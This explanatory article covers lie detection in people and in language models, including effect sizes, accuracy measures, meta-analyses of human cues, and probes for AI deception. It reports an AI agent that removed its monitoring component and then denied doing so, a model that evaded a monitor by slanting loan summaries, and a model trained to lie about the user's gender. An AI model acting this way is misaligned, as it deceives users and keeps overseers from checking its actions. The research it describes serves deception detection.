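# How well outward behavior reveals deception in people and in AI systems

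## Lies, cues and measures of accuracy

Lie detection is the attempt to work out, from the outside, whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Police officers, judges and border guards try it on people, mostly by watching and listening. More recently, researchers have tried it on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two fields use mostly the same statistical measures, and the findings in both depend a good deal on how "lie" is defined.

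Knowable Magazine's *the truth about lying* describes two wrongful convictions in which police took opposite behaviors as signs of guilt. In 1988, 17-year-old Marty Tankleff found his mother stabbed to death and his father fatally beaten in the family's house on Long Island. Police thought he seemed too calm and disbelieved his claims of innocence, and he spent 17 years in prison for the murders. Jeffrey Deskovic was 16 when detectives thought he seemed too distraught over the strangling of a classmate, and he served nearly 16 years. Both men were later exonerated.

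In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) had removed a monitoring component from a program and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### What counts as a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants someone to believe. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it is true. A suspect who thinks a shop was shut but says it was open has lied, even if the shop was open.

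A witness who misremembers the color of a car says something false by mistake. Similarly, a language model may give a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data end. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we should not expect a lie detector to flag such an answer. The model holds no contrary belief for the detector to find.

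People and AI systems can also mislead without saying anything false. A poker player who raises on a weak hand misleads opponents without making a statement. When a boss asks whether a report is finished, an employee who hasn't finished it may truthfully answer, "I worked on it all weekend." Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in AI, in which a model summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality, and the model came to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. Every statement in such a summary could still be accurate.

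Smith and colleagues worry most about strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need reliably labeled examples, and to label them they must know what the model was trying to do. Most AI tests therefore use knowing falsehoods, which are easier to establish. These are statements a model makes while believing them false, whatever its intent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a similar definition and notes that it is broader than everyday usage, which typically also requires an intent to deceive.

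Researchers can easily get a model to produce many statements it knows to be false. Cooney and colleagues ask a model trivia questions under a neutral instruction, keep the questions it answers correctly, and treat those answers as evidence of what it believes. They then ask the same questions under instructions that push the model to lie. This method doesn't require them to establish a motive. Detecting knowing falsehoods is easier than detecting deception, and arguably useful in itself. Smith and colleagues call the ability to say something one knows to be false a necessary capability for deception, so a detector of such falsehoods should also catch a good part of the deception.

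Knowing falsehood is an imperfect substitute for deception, though. An actor on stage says things he knows to be false and deceives nobody, and a model that plays a character may be doing the same, so a detector of knowing falsehoods can flag harmless fiction. It can also miss cases like the loan summaries. Smith and colleagues suggest that asking the model follow-up questions and running the detector on its answers might get around this second problem. A model that misled by slanting its account would then have to admit it, dodge the question or say something false.

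The OpenAI agent's denial was false. It was a knowing falsehood if the agent, when it answered, still believed that it had removed the monitor, and a lie only if it also meant the user to believe the denial. (Researchers dispute how far such talk of belief and intent fits a language model at all.)

### Cues and effect size

A cue is an observable feature of speech, face, voice or text that may differ between lies and truths. Examples include how often a speaker looks away, the pitch of the voice, the number of details in a story and the length of a model's answer. Tankleff's calm was also a cue. A feature can be a cue even if it turns out to be useless for detecting lies.

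Effect size, written d, measures how far a cue separates lies from truths. It is the difference between the cue's average in lies and its average in truths, divided by the standard deviation within each group. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a single case and its group's average. Suppose truthful accounts of a day contain 20 details on average and deceptive accounts contain 19, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference is 1, so d is 1 divided by 10, or 0.10.

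Dividing by the spread makes the number informative. An average gap of one detail would identify every liar if every truthful account contained exactly 20 details and every lying one exactly 19, but it is nearly useless when accounts of both kinds commonly range from 10 to 30 details.

*Dispersion matters*, a paper on how to assess tests for concealed knowledge, describes an imaginary device that displays a number from 0 to 100 whenever someone speaks. A hundred liars average 60 and a hundred truth-tellers average 30, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The averages are three standard deviations apart (d = 3), so the two groups barely overlap.

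### Accuracy, false alarms and base rates

Take a detector that examines 100 lies and 100 truths. It catches 70 of the lies and correctly clears 60 of the truths.

Suppose a detector judges 100 lies and 100 truthful statements, and correctly identifies 70 of the lies and 60 of the truths. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 130 out of 200, or 65 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of truthful statements wrongly flagged as lies, is 40 percent. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught (70 percent) and the share of truths cleared (60 percent), is also 65 percent, compared with an expected 50 percent for a coin toss.

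Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal here only because there are as many lies as truths. The base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies, is 50 percent in this example. If only 10 of 200 statements were lies, the base rate would be 5 percent. A detector that called every statement true would then get 190 right, for an accuracy of 95 percent, without catching a single lie. Its balanced accuracy would be the average of 0 percent on lies and 100 percent on truths, or 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

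*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* therefore recommends reporting accuracy on lies and on truths separately, along with their average, and stating the proportions of lies and truths whenever they are unequal. A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a detector accuses nearly everyone of lying, and where most people are truthful, a high false-positive rate produces many false accusations.

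All of these figures assume a yes-or-no verdict. Many detectors first produce a score, and someone must then choose the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truths. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well the scores separate lies from truths across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

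Suppose three lies receive scores of 9, 6 and 4, and three truths receive 7, 3 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a lie with a truth, and the lie has the higher score in seven of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. The share of correct verdicts is a separate measure that depends on the threshold. The detector gets five of the six statements right with a threshold of 3.5 and four with a threshold of 8.

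### From effect size to accuracy

Effect sizes and accuracies look like different kinds of number, and research on human cues tends to report the first while research on detectors reports the second. Under simple conditions one converts into the other. The conditions are a single cue, a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread for lies and for truths, and equal numbers of each. Then:

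- best possible accuracy = Φ(d/2)
- AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5.

To derive the first formula, we measure the cue in units of its own spread and put the average truth at 0 and the average lie at d. (If lies score lower than truths, as with the count of details, we flip the sign.) The curves for truths and lies cross halfway between, at d/2. A statement is more likely to be a lie above that point and a truth below it, so no other threshold is more accurate. The share of lies above the threshold and the share of truths below it are both Φ(d/2).

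The second formula, Φ(d/√2), gives the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random truth. The difference between their scores averages d, and its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1 because both scores vary.

| Effect size d | Best accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 52.0% | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 54.0% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 59.9% | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 69.1% | 0.76 |
| 2.00 | 84.1% | 0.92 |
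| 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.98 |

The count of details has a d of 0.10, so an observer who counted perfectly and chose the ideal threshold would judge about 52 percent of statements correctly (Φ(0.05)), compared with 50 percent by guessing.

The formula can also be used to calculate d from accuracy. Human judges get about 54 percent of statements right on average, and Φ(x) reaches 0.54 when x is about 0.10, so d is about 0.20. People therefore perform about as well as an ideal observer who has only one cue of that size. Behavior may contain more signal than this, since real judges may look at the wrong cues or weigh the right ones badly. An accuracy of 90 percent would require a d of about 2.6, which is about thirteen times larger.

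Some published values of d would give a wrong answer in the formula. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* reports a d of 0.41 for the same 54 percent, but that d measures how far the judges' accuracy stood above chance, not how far a cue separates lies from truths.

The conversion can be wrong when its conditions aren't met. Several cues together can be more accurate than the best single cue. If lies are rare enough, someone who always answers "true" will have an accuracy above Φ(d/2). AUROC, however, doesn't depend on the base rate.

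When false accusations do serious harm, researchers often fix the false-positive rate in advance, say at 1 percent, and report the share of lies the detector still catches. This is a much harder test. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a cue with a d of 1 has a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.76 but catches only about 9 percent of lies at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Even the imaginary device with a d of 3 would miss a quarter of them.

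### What a detector can read in a language model

A language model processes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers in a series of steps called layers, each using the results of the one before. It uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and the system running the model selects one. The lists in between are the model's internal activity, or activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all of them exactly, but interpreting them is harder because the numbers aren't labeled.

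Many models also produce written reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. This text may or may not faithfully describe the computation that produced the answer.

One model in Cooney and colleagues' work shows how a model's reasoning can differ from its answer. To test detectors, researchers trained the model to lie by fine-tuning it (giving it further training) to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

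An output-only detector, or black-box detector, uses only what a model writes or does. It is often a second language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the first was deceptive, sometimes after asking it further questions. Written reasoning counts as output, so two output-only detectors can use very different evidence. In the gender example, the denial looks ordinary by itself, but the reasoning is close to a confession. Another method is to ask the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and feed the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" into a simple classifier. This is a borderline case because ordinary users never see those probabilities, but they are probabilities of output, and researchers usually class the method as black-box.

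An internal-state detector, or white-box detector, also reads activations, the numbers computed inside the model. It is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to recognize a property such as lying. To build one, researchers run the model on statements they have labeled honest or dishonest and save a list of activations for each statement. They then fit one weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for dishonest statements and low for honest ones. The probe's score for a new statement is the same weighted sum, computed from that statement's activations.

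*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". The qualification matters because the same sentence can be a knowing falsehood from one model and an honest mistake from another. The team also describes a possible test that has no real equivalent with human suspects. A tester could ask the model whether it had answered everything honestly, write "yes" as the model's reply, and check whether the detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. The team says it is an open question whether detectors can work on words the model did not choose.

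A lie detector may not transfer well to speakers, models or kinds of lie it was not trained on. For example, if every dishonest example in a probe's training set came from a model playing a villain, the probe may have learned to detect villainous role-play instead of dishonesty. Testing it on more examples of the same sort would not reveal the error.

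## The case that human behavior barely shows lying

Across 32 studies that measured eye contact, with nearly 1,500 speakers in total, liars and truth-tellers did not differ on average. Yet *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a survey in which a link between lying and gaze was the most common belief about lying in 51 of 58 countries.

Eye contact is an unusually bad cue of lying, but most others are not much better. Many psychologists conclude that lying changes behavior so little that nobody, however skilled, could reliably spot lies just by watching and listening. They rely on two large bodies of research, one comparing how liars and truth-tellers behave and the other testing whether people can tell them apart.

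### How little liars' behavior differs

Hartwig and Bond give two reasons to expect only small differences in behavior between liars and truth tellers. First, people lie often in everyday life, so they get plenty of practice. Second, a truthful speaker who wants to be believed faces much the same task as a liar. An innocent suspect may also choose words carefully, try to appear calm and worry about the impression they make.

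The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by DePaulo and colleagues (2003). *Cues to deception* collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues, from blinking to how much sense a story made, differed between lies and truths. It expressed each difference as an effect size d and averaged the results for each cue.

The median effect was about 0.10, and a cue of that size, used alone, allows at most about 52 percent accuracy. Many cues, including fidgeting and blushing, had no detectable link to lying. But liars were less forthcoming and slightly more tense than truth-tellers, and their stories were less convincing and contained fewer of the small imperfections that are normal in honest accounts.

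Hartwig and Bond later obtained the study-by-study data and converted them to correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. In the table below, a minus sign means liars show less of the cue. The last column applies the single-cue bell-curve formula, Φ(d/2), to each correlation.

| Cue | Studies | Speakers | Correlation with lying | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
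| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of answer | 49 | 1,812 | −.04 | 52% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 1,491 | .00 | 50% |
| Delay before answering | 32 | 1,330 | −.02 | 51% |
| Smiling | 27 | 1,313 | .00 | 50% |
| Number of details | 24 | 883 | −.20 | 58% |
| Nervous appearance | 16 | 571 | .12 | 55% |
| Pitch of voice | 12 | 294 | .14 | 56% |
| Directness of voice | 7 | 373 | −.30 | 62% |
| Cooperativeness | 3 | 222 | −.32 | 63% |

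The strongest cues tend to be the ones that researchers have studied least. The number of details is an exception, with a fairly large effect and a reasonable number of studies behind it. Nine cues in the comparison have more than 20 studies each, and none of the other eight has a correlation stronger than .07 in either direction.

### Why the larger effects may be too large

Small studies combined with selective publication can make a weak cue look strong. Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.10, and a study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. Chance alone will typically move the measured d up or down by about 0.32. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, the measured d must reach about 0.64 in either direction, which happens in only about 6 percent of such studies (their statistical power). If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of this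 cue will be at least six times too large, and about one in five will point the wrong way.

Larger studies would solve the problem, but each would need roughly 1,570 liars and as many truth-tellers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.10. That is more people than all 49 studies of answer length had combined.

Averaging many studies doesn't help much if the studies that found nothing are missing, and many cues have only a few estimates to average. Computer simulations of deception research under these conditions suggest that many published effects could be greatly inflated, and that the existing literature can't establish whether any particular cue is real or a false positive.

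In 2015, Charles Bond and others reported a related pattern, a decline effect, in which the estimated strength of deception cues shrinks as more studies accumulate. This would be expected if the early, striking results were partly luck.

The table can also be read more favorably. Cooperativeness and directness are overall impressions, while smiling and eye contact are single behaviors. Hartwig and Bond note that overall impressions tend to be stronger cues, and this might be because they combine many small differences in behavior. With only three studies of cooperativeness, it is hard to say how much of its apparent strength comes from combining such differences and how much from luck.

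### How well people judge

People are poor at detecting lies, as we would expect if behavior carries little information. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. The judges were strangers to the speakers and had no training or special equipment. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one statement from each of 16 speakers. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and most studies used video with sound.

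The judges were correct about 54 percent of the time. In the studies that reported accuracy separately for lies and truths, they correctly classified 61.3 percent of truths and 47.6 percent of lies.

A few groups of judges scored much better than the 54 percent average. The best group averaged 73 percent and the worst 31 percent, but the extreme results came mostly from studies with few judgments. The study with the most judgments, 10,304, found an accuracy of 54.3 percent. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, after removing chance differences due to which judges took part, accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

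Seeing the speaker helped judges very little. Average accuracy was 50.5 percent for video without sound, which is about chance, 53 percent for sound alone, and 54 percent for both. In experiments that compared the formats directly, judges who read a transcript did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who could hear the speaker. Most of the little information available therefore seems to be in what people say, with perhaps some in the voice.

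Publication bias is a much smaller worry here than for the cues. More than a third of the 206 reports were unpublished, and accuracy was about the same in those (53.8 percent) as in the published ones (53.2 percent).

### The tendency to believe

In these studies people judged about 57 percent of statements to be true, although usually only half were. Researchers call this tendency truth bias. It was stronger in people who judged the person they were talking to, who called about 65 percent of statements true, compared with about 56 percent for people who watched someone else's conversation. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to label someone a liar, especially someone they are dealing with directly.

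This bias doesn't explain poor lie detection. Greater suspicion only lowers a judge's threshold for calling something a lie, which also leads to more false accusations. Across studies, the share of statements that judges believed had almost no correlation with their accuracy (−.008). Bond and DePaulo also calculated that judges with no bias in either direction could have classified 54.8 percent of statements correctly, given how far apart lies and truths seemed to them.

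The bias does affect how often people are right outside the laboratory, where lies and truths rarely come in equal numbers. Levine's encyclopedia entry *Deception Detection Accuracy* describes both the near-chance accuracy and the truth bias as well documented. His truth-default theory is meant to explain both. According to the theory, people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is true, unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with what they already know. Laboratory studies may understate this tendency because they force people to consider whether each statement is a lie.

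Levine argues that believing by default is sensible because most statements are honest. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes every statement will be right 90 percent of the time. Bond and DePaulo's average judge, with the same error rates as in the pooled studies, would be right only 60 percent of the time, and about 88 percent of that judge's accusations would be false.

Levine also suggests that accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are very bad liars and nearly everyone else is a good one. If one liar in six were always obvious, and judges guessed about everyone else, average accuracy would be 54 percent. On this account, most lies contain no usable signal, and no amount of practice at reading behavior would help judges detect them.

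### Wrong cues or missing cues?

Judges may be only 54 percent accurate because they look for the wrong things, as the widespread belief about eye contact suggests. Training could fix that. But they may instead be looking for the right things and finding very little, in which case training would not help.

A judge of lies sees only cues, so the judge's accuracy depends on how well those cues track lying and on how the judge uses them. Hartwig and Bond tried to separate these two factors with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments about things people can't observe directly, such as a disease that a doctor has to infer from symptoms.

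They first used data from 153 groups of speakers to calculate how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged deceptive. Seeming incompetent had the strongest correlation, at .59. The correlation was .49 for seeming ambivalent, −.47 for telling a plausible story, and only −.15 for eye contact. Apparently people say that they watch the eyes, but their verdicts depend much more on whether the story and the speaker are convincing.

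For 57 cues, there was enough data to compare their correlations with being judged a liar and with actually lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at .59. In 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both in the same study, the figure was .72. Judges therefore tend to rely more on the better cues, and their main error is to overestimate how strongly cues are linked to lying. The average strength of a cue's link to judgments was .25, against .09 for its link to actual lying. Plausibility, for example, has a correlation of −.47 with being judged a liar but only −.11 with being one. After allowing for this general overestimation, only one of the 57 cues, arm movements, still showed a significant mismatch.

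Of course, people may combine several cues at once. For this case the lens model splits accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = (predictability of lying) × (predictability of judgments) × (matching)

- **Predictability of lying** is how well a statistical formula can predict from the cues who is lying. The average correlation was .36, from 59 groups of speakers.
- **Predictability of judgments** is how well a formula can predict from the cues whom judges will disbelieve. The average was .63, from 30 groups.
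- **Matching** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if judges weigh the cues in roughly the way that would best identify liars.

Accuracy, expressed as a correlation between judgments and the truth, was .21. Hartwig and Bond could not measure the matching directly, so they calculated it as .21 / (.36 × .63), or about .93.

On these figures, if judges weighed the cues perfectly, so that the matching rose to 1, their accuracy would rise from .21 to only .23. If they kept their present weighting but applied it with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to about .33. But if lying were as predictable from cues as the things people judge in other fields, where the average correlation is about .80, the same judges would reach .47 without judging any better.

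The .93 is uncertain, and I would not put much weight on its second decimal place, or perhaps even its first. The calculation assumes that whatever the two formulas leave out is unrelated. If judges also pick up on some real sign of lying that nobody measured, part of their accuracy comes from that, and the matching must be lower. Using typical values from other fields, Hartwig and Bond get a figure between .73 and .86. The calculation also mixes scales, since the .21 comes from a measure based on differences among judges, while the .36 and .63 describe differences among speakers.

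Even with the lowest of these values, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the main conclusion still holds that judges fail mainly because good cues are missing.

Consistent with this conclusion, training people in the real cues to lying has done little or nothing to help them detect it. Hartwig and Bond describe one experiment in which training in genuine cues and training in made-up ones both helped slightly. Perhaps any training makes people try a little harder.

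### Do high stakes expose liars?

Most people who lie in laboratory studies are students with little to lose. The psychologist Paul Ekman has long argued that serious lies are different, because a liar who feels fear or guilt must hide the feeling as well as the facts, and some of that feeling may show.

DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to deception when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake and not just money. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation experimentally, Bond and DePaulo found that judges assessed motivated speakers slightly more accurately. Across the whole literature, however, this advantage almost disappears, with accuracy of 53.9 percent for motivated speakers and 53.4 percent for the rest.

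High stakes also make honest people look dishonest. When judges saw video without sound, they believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers but only 47 percent of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo argue that it matters little whether the motivated speaker is lying. Someone who fears not being believed may look like the popular image of a liar, and an innocent murder suspect has good reason to fear that. Jeffrey Deskovic, whose distress made detectives suspicious, may have been an example.

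By 2006 researchers had also studied lies by murderers and lies during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy in detecting high-stakes lies stayed within a few points of 50 percent. Still, a small incentive in an experiment puts much less pressure on a liar than a possible prison sentence does. This objection is the hardest to dismiss because motivation has been found to strengthen the cues to lying.

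### Does it matter that researchers studied cues one at a time?

Some defenders of nonverbal cues object that the 2003 meta-analysis tested each cue separately. One liar might hesitate and another might speak in a higher voice, so every cue could look weak on average even if most liars showed some sign.

The lens-model analysis partly addresses this, since its correlation of .36 comes from combinations of cues. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, that correlation would allow about 65 percent accuracy, which is clearly better than the 54 percent people achieve but far below 90 percent. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that there is no signal. The studies in the analysis used from 2 to 38 cues, and those with more cues did not predict lying any better. Whether cleverer combinations could do so is a separate question.

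### Are some people good at it?

Police officers, judges and customs officials have far more practice at judging lies than students do. Bond and DePaulo's pool included 2,842 people whose work supposedly gave them expertise, among them psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 direct comparisons, where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did no better. Across all studies, experts were right slightly more often, 54.5 percent of the time against 53.3 percent, but this advantage mostly vanished after adjustment for differences between the studies. The experts were also somewhat more suspicious, believing 52 percent of statements, while other people believed 56 percent.

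Experience may not help detectives spot lies because they seldom learn for certain which of their judgments were wrong. An officer who disbelieves an innocent suspect may never learn that the suspect was innocent.

Any large group of people guessing who is lying will include some high scorers by chance. This makes it hard to confirm the claim, made by some researchers, that a few rare "wizards" can detect lies with great accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 16 statements, each person with a true accuracy of 54 percent. About 23 will get at least 13 right, a score of 81 percent or more, and about five will get at least 14. On a second test, on average fewer than one of the 23 would do as well again. To show real skill, a person would have to keep scoring highly on new speakers. Hartwig and Bond cite an earlier analysis which found that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect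 lies.

### How people catch lies anyway

When people are asked how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. Bond and DePaulo note that people more often describe physical evidence or information from someone else, which may take days or months to emerge.

Knowing a speaker's motives can also help people detect lies. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment in which speakers' incentives predicted whether they would lie. Judges who knew the incentives and saw the behavior detected lies almost perfectly. A second experiment tested whether these speakers were simply bad liars and found that their behavior did not reveal their lies, so the judges had succeeded because they knew who had a reason to lie.

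## The case that faint human cues add up or can be drawn out

Twenty weak cues together may reveal more than any one alone. Researchers who think lie detection can work also argue that judges should focus on what people say instead of how they look, and that a good interviewer can widen the differences between how liars and truth-tellers behave.

### How weak cues combine

Suppose there are k cues, each with the same effect size d, and that any two of them have a correlation of r among liars and also among truth-tellers. We measure each cue in units of its own spread and add up the scores. Each cue contributes d to the gap between lies and truths, so the average totals differ by kd. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is k + k(k − 1)r, because each cue contributes 1 and each pair of cues contributes 2r. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the combined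 effect size:

D = kd / √(k + k(k − 1)r) = d√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the same bell-curve conditions as before, the best possible accuracy is Φ(D/2).

| Number of cues | d of each cue | Correlation between cues | Combined D | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 19 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.18 | 72% |
| 19 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 59% |

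The last two rows use figures from criteria-based content analysis, a checklist of 19 features that trained assessors look for in a statement. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, give 0.27 as the average effect of these features. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration.

Correlated cues add less than independent ones because they partly repeat each other. A talkative person mentions more places, times and names whether lying or not, so counting all three is not much better than counting one. If each cue has an effect size of d and each pair has a correlation of r, the combined effect size D levels off at d/√r as the number of cues grows. With a correlation of 0.3, no number of cues with a d of 0.27 would give even 60 percent accuracy. Independent cues have no such limit, but 90 percent accuracy would take about 90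 of them at a d of 0.27, or about 660 at a d of 0.10.

Cues differ in strength, and a formula that gives the stronger ones more weight can detect deception more accurately than a simple total. Some cues may also be negatively correlated, which makes combining them more useful. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much combining cues helps in practice.

### Results from combined cues

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled results from 144 groups of speakers, with 26,866 messages in total. For each group, researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from two or more cues, about 11 on average. Hartwig and Bond left out machine-learning studies.

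The combined cues had an average correlation of .52 with lying, while the strongest single cue in each group averaged .43. Under the bell-curve assumptions, these correspond to accuracies of about 73 and 68 percent, so combining cues added only about five percentage points. Both accuracies are too high, because researchers already knew which messages were lies when they fitted the formula or picked the best cue. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that such analyses "capitalize on chance". They used a standard correction to estimate how well a typical formula would do on new messages, and the correlation for the combined cues fell to .42, which they convert to an accuracy of 67.86 percent.

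That widely quoted 68 percent was therefore calculated, rather than measured on new speakers. Hartwig and Bond do not report how many of the 144 formulas had been tested on new data, but probably few had. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, among papers on verbal lie detection from 2010 to 2017 that reported an accuracy, 81 percent had tested their formula on the same data that produced it.

The correction also depends on sample size, since a formula fitted to more messages loses less accuracy on new ones. One unusual study used 255 cues and 8,406 utterances from only 32 speakers. Leaving it out of the averages lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 66 percent. But the median study had only about 60 messages. For a formula with nine cues fitted to that many messages, the same correction gives about 62 percent.

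Even 62 percent is clearly better than the 54 percent that human judges achieve, and the whole range is close to the 65 percent implied by Hartwig and Bond's earlier lens-model analysis. The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because a formula needs many statements from similar situations that are already known to be true or deceptive, and someone listening to a stranger has no such examples.

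As in the lens-model analysis, formulas with more cues did no better, which we would expect if additional cues mostly repeat the earlier ones. High stakes also made little difference. The correlation was .55 in the 16 groups with highly motivated liars, most of whom were covering up a crime, and .54 in groups with no special motivation. This counts against the idea that serious lies are much easier to spot, and suggests that laboratory lies are not unusually hard to detect. Evidence from real cases is limited because the truth is often uncertain. One of the 16 groups consisted of 60 criminal suspects, and Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag point out in *Reading Lies* that the researchers did not know which of them were lying.

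Matsumoto and Hwang (2020), in a paper hosted by a company that sells lie-detection training, cite the 68 percent as evidence that clusters of nonverbal behavior separate liars from truth-tellers. But nearly half of the cues in the pooled studies concerned the content of speech, and only about a fifth were visible, so the figure is weak evidence about nonverbal behavior alone.

### Why words may reveal more than demeanor

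Liars and truth-tellers both try to look calm, but a liar also has to invent an account, keep it consistent and avoid details that someone could disprove, while a truth-teller can report what they remember. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, give this difference as a reason to expect words to reveal more than demeanor does.

Verbal cues have shown a modest advantage over nonverbal ones in studies. Vrij and colleagues examined the 50 cues with at least six estimates each in the 2003 meta-analysis. Lies and truths differed significantly on 9 of the 35 cues with a nonverbal element and 8 of the 18 with a verbal element (a few cues have both). Among the significant cues, the average effect size (d) was 0.25 for nonverbal cues and 0.30 for verbal ones. In Hartwig and Bond's pooled studies, the mix of verbal, vocal and visible cues made no significant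 difference to how well a formula predicted lying.

Criteria-based content analysis, the 19-item checklist, is probably the most widely used verbal method, and courts in many countries admit it. Its items include unexpected complications, admitted gaps in memory and excuses for the culprit. Brennen and Magnussen say its accuracy is usually reported as around 70 percent, but falls to about 58 percent after a correction for testing formulas on the same data that produced them. They add that even with an optimistic estimate of the method's effect, an assessor who wanted to catch 95 percent of lies would have to reject 75 percent of true statements. Limiting false accusations to 1 percent of true statements would mean catching fewer than 9 percent of lies.

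*I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found no clear benefit from hiding speakers' appearance, which should help judges if appearance mostly distracts them. In the study, 246 people each judged eight short accounts of a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, and half of the accounts were invented. Average accuracy was 47 percent for people who watched videos, 50 percent for those who heard only the sound and 49 percent for those who read transcripts, differences small enough to be due to chance. Across all three formats, people correctly judged 59 percent of truths but only 38 percent of lies.

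One possible reason is that people do not know which verbal cues to look for. When Bogaard and colleagues asked participants about detail, 35 percent said liars give less and 37 percent said they give more. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues found true accounts slightly more credible, but they were no better at identifying lies.

### Judging only the amount of detail

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, made the judges' task much simpler by asking them to ignore everything except how fully an account described details such as people, places, actions and times.

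In the early experiments, judges read students' accounts of their last 15 minutes on campus. Some of the students had just staged the theft of an exam and made up an innocent story. The researchers averaged the judges' ratings of each account, found the threshold that best separated lies from truths in one experiment, and applied it to the ratings from another. The threshold classified 65 to 67 percent of accounts correctly, compared with 50 to 52 percent when judges rated truthfulness in whatever way they liked. But the two experiments used the same 64 accounts with different judges, so they do not show that the threshold would work for new speakers.

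In a later experiment, four interviewers questioned 44 students live, scored the detail in each account from 0 to 10, and classified any account that scored 6 or more as true. They correctly classified 91 percent of the truth-tellers and 67 percent of the liars, or 79 percent overall.

Using more cues made judges less accurate. In two further experiments, people who considered only detail were right 59 and 66 percent of the time, while those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted memory gaps were right 54 and 59 percent of the time. In principle, extra valid cues should not reduce accuracy, but the judges had to combine them in their heads and may have given a weak cue more weight than a strong one.

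The 79 percent probably depends a good deal on the setting. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, report that the interviewers' detail scores averaged 7.17 for truths and 4.48 for lies. Given the spread of those scores, d is about 1.8, which would allow about 82 percent accuracy. They also cite a d of 0.94 for detail in alibi studies and about 0.3 in the 2003 meta-analysis, which would allow only about 68 and 56 percent. The rule works best when truth-tellers can describe a recent event at length and have every reason to. It would help much less with a short denial or a statement of opinion.

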